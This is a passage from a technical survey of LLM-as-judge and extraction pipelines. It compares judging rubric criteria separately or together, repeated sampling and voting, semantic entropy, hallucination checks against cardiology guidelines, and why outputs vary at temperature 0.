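Interference between criteria makes verdicts less consistent when a model judges them together, but judging each criterion separately could still produce worse verdicts. The interference study used GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench as a reference, and the table shows how often each model agreed with them.

| Model | Separate calls | Combined call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |
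| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |

Verdicts from separate calls were slightly closer to GPT-4.1's for the two larger models and further from them for the two smaller ones. With 50 conversations and up to ten criteria each, the difference between the two modes for Qwen3-14B is at most three verdicts. GPT-4.1 is also a judge that can be wrong, so these figures do not establish which mode is right more often.

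In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that judges were much more accurate at checking whether answers had followed instructions when they assessed each criterion in a separate call. With reasoning before each verdict, Qwen2.5-32B had a balanced accuracy of 77.4% with separate calls and 69.9% with the whole checklist in one call. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 82.2% and 70.4%. The gap varied greatly by task. For GPT-4.1, it was almost 26 points on conversations with several turns but less than 2 points on system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model.

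The way the researchers built this benchmark probably exaggerates the gap. They first had four models judge each checklist in a single call, then discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. This removed many cases that combined calls handle well. The models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time. If they were unanimous, their verdict became the reference label, and if not, two stronger models settled it. The final labels agreed with human ones on 85% of a sample of 160, so they are reasonable, but the selection of cases and many of the labels favor separate calls.

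Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by using human labels for every criterion. On a fifth of their benchmark, they tested six judges with one criterion per call and with various numbers of criteria per call. For research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens, combining criteria sometimes raised accuracy slightly and sometimes lowered it slightly. For records of coding work, which averaged about 49,000 tokens, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Evidence about one criterion can be scattered across many steps of a coding record, and in a combined call the judge has to find it for several criteria at once.

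### The largest comparison with human labels

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the broadest test of judging criteria together versus one at a time in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They drew nine sets of texts, including chemistry answers, medical replies, essays by English learners and chatbot dialogues, from seven public benchmarks with human judgments. The 1,021 texts had 5,003 criteria to judge, some yes/no and most on ordered scales.

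Three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, evaluated everything both with the criteria combined in one prompt and with each criterion in a separate prompt. The wording of each criterion and the order of its answer options stayed the same, but the combined prompt needed a different reply format, and the researchers ran it eight days later. They also reran the combined calls for about a tenth of the texts to measure random variation.

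| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy change with combined calls, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| 95% interval | 0.4 to 2.6 | 0.5 to 2.3 | −0.7 to 1.4 |
| Change without the learner essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differed between modes | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed when combined calls were rerun | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Extra disagreement between modes on the rerun texts, in points | 9.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
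| Cost of separate calls | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Cost of combined calls | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |

Neither mode was clearly more accurate. The small overall gains for Luna and Gemini came from the learner essays, where Luna's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 20.0% and Gemini's from 29.8% to 35.9%. Only these two of the 27 changes remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons. Without the essays, all three intervals included zero.

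Even the gains on essays may come from a general shift toward higher scores rather than better reading. Every judge graded the essays much more harshly than the human raters did, and combined calls made Luna and Gemini slightly less harsh. Luna's average score rose from 1.28 levels below the human average to 1.05 below. That shift could explain why its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% for syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% for cohesion.

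The modes still disagreed on many verdicts, and by more than random variation explains. Similar accuracy is compatible with this, as Xie and Alanwar show for yes/no verdicts:

share of changed verdicts = error rate 1 + error rate 2 − 2 × share wrong in both modes

Judging criteria together and judging them one at a time can be equally accurate but give different verdicts. If each mode is wrong on 20% of criteria, and both are wrong on 14%, their verdicts differ on 12%. A test that compares only accuracy would miss this, and it can also miss a change in strictness. In Xie and Alanwar's test, one model flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it judged them alone and 31% when it judged them in batches, while its ability to rank harmful comments above harmless ones hardly changed.

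In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, judging criteria in separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them together but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the judge's output, and the judge writes a verdict and an explanation for each criterion either way. Providers also charge less for the opening of a prompt when it matches the opening of a recent request. In this test the criterion came before the text under evaluation, so almost none of Luna's separate requests qualified for the lower price on that text. Putting the text first and the criterion last would probably reduce the cost.

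A failed combined call also loses more verdicts than a failed separate one. DeepSeek lost nine verdicts to nine failed separate requests, and 24 to five failed combined requests.

These results apply to fairly short texts and recent judges that reason before answering. They are a better guide for such a pipeline than *RubricEval* is, but they do not rule out losses like those Peng and colleagues found on long coding records. If the verdicts serve as a reward for training, accuracy is not the only consideration, because Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that more accurate judgments did not always produce better models.

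### Decision models and shared errors

Rao and Callison-Burch mainly set out to compare these judges with decision models, which read the whole rubric in one request, return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They tested TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Across both modes, the language model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as a decision model and took 5 to 350 times as long.

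Judges that used separate calls cost more but were little more accurate. In 27 comparisons with these judges, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and significantly less accurate in five. The remaining differences were not significant.

The two kinds of judge also made many of the same mistakes. The researchers took Jev's most confident errors on the scored criteria and checked how the three language models had answered. With separate calls, 96.0% of the models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. With combined calls, 96.8% did. Rater disagreement or conventions missing from the rubrics could explain some of these shared errors, and splitting the calls cannot fix either problem.

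Shared errors limit what a second judge can add. A pipeline that accepts a decision model's confident verdicts and sends the rest to a language model mainly lowers cost. Rao and Callison-Burch found that such a pipeline beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when they chose the confidence threshold using the human labels.

### Splitting relevance into criteria

Search evaluation offers another test of separate calls. A judge usually gives each passage one relevance grade from 0 to 3. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, split this decision into four:

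- **Exactness:** how precisely the passage answers the query.
- **Coverage:** how much of the passage discusses the query and related topics.
- **Topicality:** whether the passage is about the whole subject of the query.
- **Contextual fit:** whether the passage gives useful background.

The model scores each of the four criteria in a separate call. In a fifth call, it reads the query, the passage and the four scores, then gives the final grade. Another variant saves the fifth call by having a program add up the scores and convert the total into a grade.

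With LLaMA-3-8B, the four-criteria method ranked search systems in almost the same order as human grades. Kendall's tau was 0.952 on the main dataset, compared with 0.931 for UMBRELA, an established single-prompt method. On two older datasets, the four-criteria method was level with UMBRELA on one (0.871 against 0.870) and behind on the other (0.871 against 0.894).

The grades were much less reliable than the rankings. Only 39% matched the human grade exactly, and 23% were off by at least two levels, nearly always because the model was too lenient. As with automatic key points, the errors largely cancel out in a ranking of systems but remain in individual grades.

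Splitting the judgment into four criteria may have contributed little. Topicality alone gave a tau of 0.955 on the main dataset, slightly higher than all four criteria together. Farzi and Dietz did not test the four criteria in one combined call, so their results support breaking up a vague question more than they support using separate calls. The method also took about 5.4 times as long as UMBRELA with this model.

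### Training a judge to ignore the other criteria

The interference study proposes a remedy called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), which trains a model to reason in a combined call as it would in separate ones. It needs no human labels. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model evaluates an answer against a full list of criteria, writing an analysis and a verdict for each.
2. A program cuts the output into one segment per criterion.
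3. A second copy of the model, the teacher, processes each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible next token.
4. Training moves the first model's probabilities, which it produced with the full list in view, toward the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights then move very slightly toward those of the trained model, so the target changes slowly.

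A second part of the training objective keeps the verdict and formatting tokens close to what the teacher would produce with the full list. Without it, the model soon lost the ability to write structured output. During training, the researchers also shuffled the criteria and sometimes added unrelated ones.

The table gives percentages before and after training. The first three columns show how often separate and combined verdicts matched. The last column shows how often combined verdicts on HealthBench matched GPT-4.1's.

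| Model | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK | Match with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9 → 87.4 | 77.4 → 91.4 | 72.0 → 81.0 | 77.3 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 → 90.3 | 76.8 → 90.0 | 72.2 → 80.3 | 79.5 → 80.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 → 88.1 | 72.0 → 88.0 | 70.1 → 83.6 | 81.5 → 81.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3 → 83.0 | 71.1 → 85.3 | 60.9 → 72.2 | 72.6 → 75.5 |

Consistency improved in every case except Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. The gains were largest on ResearchQA, where Qwen3-8B's average gap stayed at about 0.08 levels whether the list had two criteria or eight. Some of the improvement carried over to new data. After training only on ResearchQA, Qwen3-14B's match rate rose from 72.2% to 82.0% on FLASK and from 87.4% to 89.0% on HealthBench.

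The researchers conclude that SARA preserves the quality of judgments, but Qwen3-8B is an exception. Before training, its combined verdicts were closer to GPT-4.1's than its separate verdicts were. After training, they were only about as close as the separate ones. SARA can only make combined verdicts resemble separate ones, so it improves accuracy only when the separate ones are more accurate.

SARA also requires access to a model's weights, which rules out most commercial judges. It lengthens outputs, from an average of 466 tokens to 762 for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, so a combined call saves less. It worked less well when Qwen3-14B reasoned in a hidden block before answering, because the reasoning mixed several criteria and the program could not separate them cleanly. In that mode, the share of ResearchQA samples with every verdict matching rose only from 22% to 29%, compared with 23% to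 52% in the ordinary mode.

### When criteria inform one another

The property at the start of this section assumes that every criterion makes sense on its own. Suppose the bridge rubric has one criterion for mentioning that repairs are expensive and another for giving the figure of 4 million. A judge that sees only the first might require a figure, but a judge that sees both can tell that a general statement is enough for the first. The interference study acknowledges that related criteria may provide useful context, but its tests count any resulting change as interference, whether it helps or harms. The receipt experiment in the previous section found a benefit from keeping related questions together.

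Seeing several items at once can also help a judge use a scale. When Xie and Alanwar had four larger models grade comments for harm one at a time, the models gave many comments the same level. When the models graded comments in batches, their grades separated harmful comments from harmless ones slightly better. However, this benefit may not extend to scoring one answer on several criteria in the same call, since that may not give the judge anything to compare.

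The simplest way to provide context without combining criteria in one call is to rewrite each criterion so that it stands alone. Where that is impractical, a pipeline can group closely related criteria in one call and put unrelated ones in separate calls. It can also include the full rubric in every call but request only one verdict. This prevents earlier verdicts from influencing later ones, but the wording of the other criteria can still affect the result.

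None of these studies tested such compromises directly. A developer can test them on a few dozen human-labeled answers by running both modes, repeating the combined call with the criteria reordered, and counting errors and changed verdicts. For long records of agent work, Peng and colleagues' results support starting with separate calls. For short texts and a capable judge, a combined call is a reasonable starting point if the total score matters more than any single verdict.

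## Repeating an extraction and keeping what recurs

The quotation checks described earlier can remove false key points but cannot find missing ones. Sending the same extraction request several times can help with both problems. A model tends to list a clearly stated fact on every run, whereas its guesses tend to vary. A pipeline can therefore count how many runs produced each point and keep those that recur.

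### From self-consistency to semantic entropy

Self-consistency, introduced in 2022, applies this idea to questions with a single answer. The model solves the same problem several times with some randomness, and the pipeline keeps the most common final answer. If three lines of reasoning end in 42 and two end in other numbers, the pipeline keeps 42.

SelfCheckGPT (2023) uses agreement between samples to detect errors in longer texts. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as sampling several outputs and looking for sentences on which they disagree. The method takes one answer as the main text and checks whether the other samples support or contradict each sentence in it. It needs only the model's text output, so it works with commercial models.

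Semantic entropy, which a 2024 paper in *Nature* made widely known, measures how much a set of sampled answers differs in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes how the method groups the answers. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other. A program compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group and starts a new group if none fits. With p as the share of answers in each group and ln as the natural logarithm, the formula is:

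semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Suppose a model says five times how long the bridge will stay closed, and the answers are "nine months", "9 months", "three quarters of a year", "six months" and "a year". The first three mean the same, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95

The entropy would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if all five differed. Without the grouping step, the three wordings of "nine months" would count as three different answers, and the entropy would also be 1.61. The method can also weight each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but this requires access to token probabilities.

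### Results on newer models

Studies of these methods usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods on 600 responses from four very small models, with five samples per question. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.638, lower than the 0.688 for asking the model to evaluate its own answer. Semantic entropy tended to give higher error scores to correct answers than to wrong ones.

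Models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters may be too weak for agreement to mean much. But *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets using newer Llama and Qwen models, and also found none that worked reliably everywhere. How well a detector worked depended on the task and the model, and collecting the evidence, such as extra samples, often used the most resources.

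Rejecting answers on which the samples disagree also removes correct ones. *Do I Really Know?* reports results for models that declined to answer trivia questions when their samples disagreed. For Llama-3.1-8B, wrong answers fell from 14.8% of all questions to 2.1%, but correct answers fell from 79.9% to 58.4%. For Gemma-2-9B, wrong answers fell less, from 22.0% to 11.3%, and correct answers fell only slightly, from 77.0% to 74.0%. A developer therefore has to test the rule on the model the pipeline will use.

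### Voting on a list of key points

A list needs one more step than a single answer, because the pipeline has to work out which points in different runs are the same:

1. Send the same extraction request k times, each time in a fresh call.
2. Group the points that mean the same.
3. Count the runs in which each group appears, counting a run once even if it repeats the point.
4. Keep every group that appears in at least m runs, using one of its wordings.

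If each run lists a certain point with probability p, the chance that at least three of five runs list it is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For a true point that the model finds 80% of the time, this is 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942. The table gives the chance that a point ends up in the final list under different rules.

| Point | One run | Any of five runs | At least three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
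| True, found 80% of the time | 80% | over 99.9% | 94% | 33% |
| True, found 40% of the time | 40% | 92% | 32% | 1% |
| Invented, recurs 20% of the time | 20% | 67% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Invented, recurs 90% of the time | 90% | over 99.9% | 99% | 59% |

A majority vote makes common points more likely to appear in the final list and rare points less likely, whether or not they are true. This helps keep true points that the model usually finds and remove invented points that it seldom repeats. But a majority vote is more likely than a single run to miss a true point that the model finds less than half the time.

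Suppose a source has ten true points that each run finds 80% of the time, and the model has ten possible inventions that each appear in 20% of runs. On average, a single run lists 8 true points and 2 inventions. Keeping everything from five runs gives 10 true points and 6.7 inventions, keeping what appears in at least three gives 9.4 and 0.6, and keeping only what appears in all five gives 3.3 and almost none. In this example, the majority rule keeps more true points and fewer inventions than a single run, while each of the other two rules reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

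The best threshold depends on how often the model invents things. Noroozizadeh and Weiss (2025), in *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs*, checked 1,517 medical events that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 had extracted from ten case reports and found no invented events. A low threshold makes sense for a task like that, because a higher one would mostly remove true events. Choosing key points also requires the model to judge what matters, so a true point that appears in only one run of five may be too minor to include.

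Like importance weights, the list serves for every answer, so five extractions add little to the total cost.

### Where matching breaks

The calculation above assumes that the program recognizes a point whenever it recurs. If it misses a quarter of the recurrences because the wording has changed, a true point found in 80% of runs is counted in only 60%. Its chance of being kept by a three-of-five vote then falls from 94% to 68%.

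Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, found it harder to match different names for the same item than to decide whether a candidate was valid. They had models list the sensors and other control components described in patents. One component might appear as "front radar", "obstacle detection sensor" and "LiDAR unit". When they asked a model whether two such names meant the same thing without showing it the document, the answer was nearly always no unless the names were almost identical. They got better results by supplying the document and asking whether both names referred to the same component in it.

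A method that takes less computation is to convert each point into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and match points whose embeddings are close. Noroozizadeh and Weiss did this with a fixed distance limit. A looser limit finds more paraphrases but also matches points that differ. "The bridge will stay closed for nine months" and "the bridge will stay closed for six months" are likely to have very similar embeddings, although they contradict each other. A study of cardiology guidelines, described below, avoids such mistakes by never matching claims that contain different numbers. The numbers must first be put in the same format, or this rule would also separate "9 months" from "nine months".

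A different error occurs when some runs split a point that others keep whole. Suppose two runs list the nine-month closure (A) and the repair cost (B) separately, two combine them in one sentence, and the fifth lists only A. The combined sentence implies both A and B, but neither alone implies the combined sentence, so a two-way test treats all three as different points. A gets three votes, while B and the combined sentence get two each. With a threshold of three, the final list omits B, although four of the five runs found it.

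One remedy is to count the runs whose full list implies a point, instead of looking for one equivalent point in each run. A would then get five votes and B four. The combined sentence would also get four, so the pipeline would have to remove it as a duplicate. Another option is to tell the model to put one fact in each point, which makes splits less common but probably does not eliminate them.

### Pooling first and checking afterwards

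Chen and Fleming kept everything that any extraction found, then voted on whether each candidate was valid. Their method starts with up to four extraction prompts, each asking for the complete list. They tested it on 100 patents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen VL-Max.

The table gives the average results before validation. The third column shows what recall would be if every component had the same 65.6% chance of appearing in each extraction.

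| Extractions pooled | Recall | Recall if all components were equally easy to find | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 87.8% | 88.1% | 33.1% |
| 3 | 90.7% | 95.9% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 92.1% | 98.6% | 16.9% |

The second extraction helped about as much as the simple calculation predicts, but the third and fourth helped much less, probably because some components were difficult to find on every attempt. Chen and Fleming present a proof that omissions fall exponentially with more extractions, but measured recall levels off because the chance of success varies between components.

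Chen and Fleming attribute the drop in precision mainly to different names for the same component, rather than to invented components. These names count as extra items until the pipeline merges them.

In the validation stage, the model answered separate prompts on whether each candidate was valid and whether it was another name for a component already on the list. The method kept a candidate if it received at least half of the votes. With four extractions and four validation votes, recall was 81.4% and precision was 73.8%. Both were much higher than with a single extraction, although validation lost about 11 points of the recall gained from pooling.

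Two validation votes achieved most of this, with a recall of 79.5% and a precision of 71.0%. Three votes did worse, with a recall of 76.8% and a precision of 67.6%. The voting rule may explain the lower recall, since one vote in two is enough to keep a candidate but one in three is not. But a stricter rule should have raised precision, so the choice of prompts or chance probably also affected the results.

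The prompts in each stage were worded differently and sometimes took different approaches, such as tracing a control loop or working backwards from a function. The experiment therefore shows the value of several varied attempts, but not how much four identical requests would have helped.

### Repeated checks against cardiology guidelines

The choice between pooling and voting also arises when a pipeline repeats a check. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) studied this with 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. GPT-4.1-mini then split the answer into claims and compared each general medical claim with five retrieved guideline passages. It flagged any claim that it judged a passage to contradict, and GPT-5.4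 rewrote the flagged claims. This process could repeat up to three times. The researchers ran the whole pipeline three times with each of four retrieval setups.

They then reviewed all 606 flags from the first round of checking by hand. Only 284 of the flagged claims (47%) were real hallucinations. Another 235 agreed with the guideline, so the checker was wrong to flag them. The rest were supported by another source (50) or followed a different version of the guideline (37). The share of correct flags ranged from 44.7% to 50.6% across the four retrieval setups.

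The 284 correct flags referred to 59 different false claims, because several runs often flagged the same one. A single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of these claims, while three runs pooled caught 71% to 80%. Only about 12% of the claims in the pooled results appeared in all three runs. The table shows how many of the 59 claims different rules would have caught, with ranges across the four setups.

| Rule | False claims caught, out of 59 |
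|---|---|
| Average single run | 21 to 24 |
| Flagged in any of three runs | 42 to 47 |
| Flagged in at least two runs | 16 to 20 |
| Flagged in all three runs | 5 or 6 |

A majority vote would have caught fewer false claims than a single run, as the earlier calculation predicts for anything a run finds less than half the time. Masimov and colleagues recommend pooling three runs where missing an error would be serious, and note that the extra runs cost only a few cents per question.

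The recall figures include only false claims that at least one run flagged, so the true recall is lower. Each run also seems to have started with a newly written answer. If so, some claims may not have appeared in every answer, and the figures do not measure how consistently the checker treats the same text.

Comparing the four retrieval setups avoids the second problem because all four checked the same answer within each run. However, they retrieved different passages, so they were not exact repetitions. The table shows what happens to the checker's 160 distinct flagged claims as the rule becomes stricter.

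| Setups that flagged the claim | Claims flagged | Real hallucinations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 160 | 59 | 36.9% |
| At least two | 110 | 46 | 41.8% |
| At least three | 75 | 38 | 50.7% |
| All four | 55 | 31 | 56.4% |

A flag was more likely to be correct when the setups agreed, but 44% of the claims that all four flagged were not real hallucinations. Requiring all four to agree would also have missed 28 of the 59 false claims.

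GPT-5.4 rechecked the 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had flagged and 300 that it had accepted, using the same prompt and passages. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.505. GPT-5.4 confirmed 82.4% of the real hallucinations but also repeated 113 of GPT-4.1-mini's 235 mistaken flags. A second model may add little when it sees the same misleading passage as the first.

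Disagreement over accepted claims was more useful. GPT-5.4 disputed only 11 of the 300. A physician who reviewed claims without seeing either model's verdict found that 3 of those 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 had not disputed. The numbers are small, but they support having a person check disputed claims first.

From this review, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were false, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. That would be about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims, more than the 284 correct flags. The interval corresponds to a range of about 100 to nearly 1,000 false claims.

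After the rewriting rounds, the final answers still contained 49 flagged claims that were actually wrong, and the correction process had introduced 17 of them (35%). When the checker wrongly rejects a true claim, the rewriting model is told to correct it and may make it false. This happened to 15 of the 75 distinct claims that the checker had rejected by mistake.

Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. But that figure counts only claims the checker still flagged at the end, so it leaves out any false claims the checker accepted.

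Pooling the flags from several runs collects the mistaken ones as well as the correct ones. A pipeline that deletes or rewrites every flagged point would therefore spoil more good points with three runs than with one. This is another reason to set flagged points aside for a second look.

### Agreement as a confidence label

A pipeline can also use agreement between runs to decide which results need human attention, without deleting anything. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, did this for literature reviews of cancer drug trials. Three language models worked together to extract survival times and response rates from publications about 30 trials, with three rounds of correction. Each result then received a confidence label:

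- **High:** every attempt gave exactly the same value, and the source clearly linked it to the right group of patients.
- **Medium:** at least half of the attempts matched, or all matched but the source was somewhat ambiguous.
- **Low:** most attempts gave different values, or the source was missing or unclear.

The researchers counted an entry as correct only if the value and both ends of its confidence interval exactly matched the publication.

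| Confidence | Entries | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 741 | 670 | 90.4% |
| Medium | 29 | 12 | 41.4% |
| Low | 34 | 8 | 23.5% |

The labels clearly separate reliable entries from unreliable ones. However, 71 of the 114 errors had a high-confidence label, because most entries did. If people corrected every medium- and low-confidence entry, they would review 8% of the data and raise overall accuracy from 85.8% to 91.2%.

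Ren and colleagues also flagged high-confidence entries from poor sources, such as blurred figures or publications with conflicting versions of the data. They attribute 50 of the 71 high-confidence errors to such sources. Correcting these as well would raise accuracy to 97.4%. A blurred figure can cause the same error in every attempt, so it makes sense to check source quality separately from agreement between attempts.

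The three rounds were not independent, because the later rounds reread the source and corrected earlier values. A model that sees an existing value may keep it even if it would have given a different one in a fresh call. Some of the agreement may therefore come from copying, which would make the high-confidence label less informative than agreement between separate runs.

### Errors that recur in every run

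In an earlier example, a model mistook a feared two-year closure of the bridge for the actual one. If it makes this mistake in nine runs out of ten, keeping the points that appear in at least three of five runs will put the false point on the list 99% of the time, compared with 90% for a single run. Averaging repeated scores, covered in the next section, also fails to remove errors that the model makes consistently.

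Omissions can be equally persistent. Noroozizadeh and Weiss had models extract events from the same ten case reports five times and compared the later runs with the first. They also compared each model's output with clinicians' lists for a set of 40 reports.

| Model | Events from the first run found again in later runs | Clinicians' events found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% to 95% | 76% |
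| GPT-5 | 91% to 94% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% to 85% | 79% |

Llama 3.3 was the most consistent of the three but found the fewest of the clinicians' events. Since its runs were similar, pooling them would probably recover few of the missing events. Switching to GPT-5 would help more. The clinicians' lists are also an imperfect standard, because two clinicians working separately on five other reports matched on only 68% of events.

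Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeated errors on trivia and science questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave a wrong answer with the same meaning in 15 further samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse. This follows almost automatically from the definition, because semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples and self-consistent errors produce samples that agree.

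Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If this also holds for current models, which the study did not test, voting will catch a shrinking share of the errors that remain.

Errors within a single long output can also become harder to detect as they accumulate. Chakrabarti found that, in answers written by small Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one in a series. There were also almost four times as many of these later claims. A detector based on disagreement would therefore give its weakest warnings about most of the unsupported claims. Checking each claim in a fresh call, as described earlier, may help.

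A different model can catch some errors that another run of the same model would repeat. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap was much higher in the cardiology study, where the second checker repeated 48% of the first one's mistaken flags. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the trivia models answered from memory and had different gaps in their knowledge, while both cardiology checkers read the same passages. A key-point extractor also works from a supplied text, so a second model may share more of its misreadings than the trivia result suggests.

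## Repeating a judgment: what averaging corrects and what it costs

A pipeline can repeat its judgments as well as its extractions, then take the majority verdict or the average score. This helps more when more of the judge's error varies from call to call.

### How much judgments change between runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with the same prompts and settings. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each model agreed with itself. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8. On MT-Bench, where the judge compares two conversations, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons. The task is hard for people too, since alpha between different human judges was 0.478. On SummaC,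 where the judge only decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, alpha was higher for all three models, at 0.326, 0.628 and 0.788 respectively.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose between two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. The disagreement was concentrated in certain questions. The rate was 4% to 6% for the median question, but each judge exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29.

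These figures probably overstate the random variation in ordinary use. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and randomized the order of the answers between trials, so a judge that always preferred the first answer would switch its choice in about half of the trials without any randomness of its own.

Yagubyan then drew smaller sets of trials at random and counted how often their majority matched that of all 50. The table shows how many trials a set needed for its majority to match 90% or 95% of the time.

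| Questions | Votes for 90% | Votes for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Less than 10% of verdicts off the majority | 1 | 3 |
| At least 10% off the majority | 15 | More than 50 |

If every question had the average rate of 13.6%, the majority of three votes would match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time (0.864³ + 3 × 0.864² × 0.136 = 0.95). It took 11 votes because a few questions were close to an even split. When a judge prefers one answer 60% of the time, the majority of 11 votes favors that answer only about 75% of the time, and the majority of 51 votes about 93%. A developer could reasonably record such a question as a tie instead of collecting more votes. Matching the 50-trial verdict shows only that the vote is stable, because that verdict is not a human label.

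Yes/no verdicts on narrow criteria can be much steadier, as Wang and colleagues' test in the first section showed.

Scores can vary more between runs than the difference they are meant to measure. When Yagubyan's judges scored single answers from 1 to 10, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.6 points. The average scores of the two answers to a question typically differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

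### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

At temperature 0, a model always chooses the most probable next token, so the same request should always produce the same output. In Yagubyan's test, however, setting the temperature to 0 only reduced the share of verdicts that differed from the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The changing order of the answers may explain some of the remaining variation. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-4o Mini the same items ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The scores still varied, and answer order cannot explain that variation.

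Computers round numbers because they store them with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that kept three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it would round 100.4 down to 100 after each addition. It would calculate 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it would round 100.8 up.

Rounding makes the output vary only when the order of the calculation changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the order changes because a server processes requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch affects how the hardware divides up long sums, so other users' traffic can slightly change the numbers behind a judge's verdict. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these differences pass through the model's layers and from token to token until one of them changes the output. This is most likely when two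 tokens are almost equally probable. All later text then builds on a different token, so a judge that reasons at length before its verdict probably has more chances to diverge.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists further causes, including reuse of cached calculations and designs that send each token through only part of the model. A seed fixes the random draw between tokens but does not affect rounding. In thousands of outputs from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, the researchers found few differences, concentrated at a small number of token positions.

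Operators can solve the batching problem with calculation routines that give the same result for any batch size. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab has published such routines, and some serving software has begun to use them. Developers who use a commercial model through its provider usually cannot choose them.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose the correct score for the bridge answer is 7 out of 10. Over many calls, the judge's scores average 7.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The persistent error b is then 0.5, and the run-to-run variance s² is 1. Averaging k independent calls leaves b unchanged and divides the variance by k:

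expected squared error = b² + s²/k

| Calls (k) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 + 0.33 = 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 |
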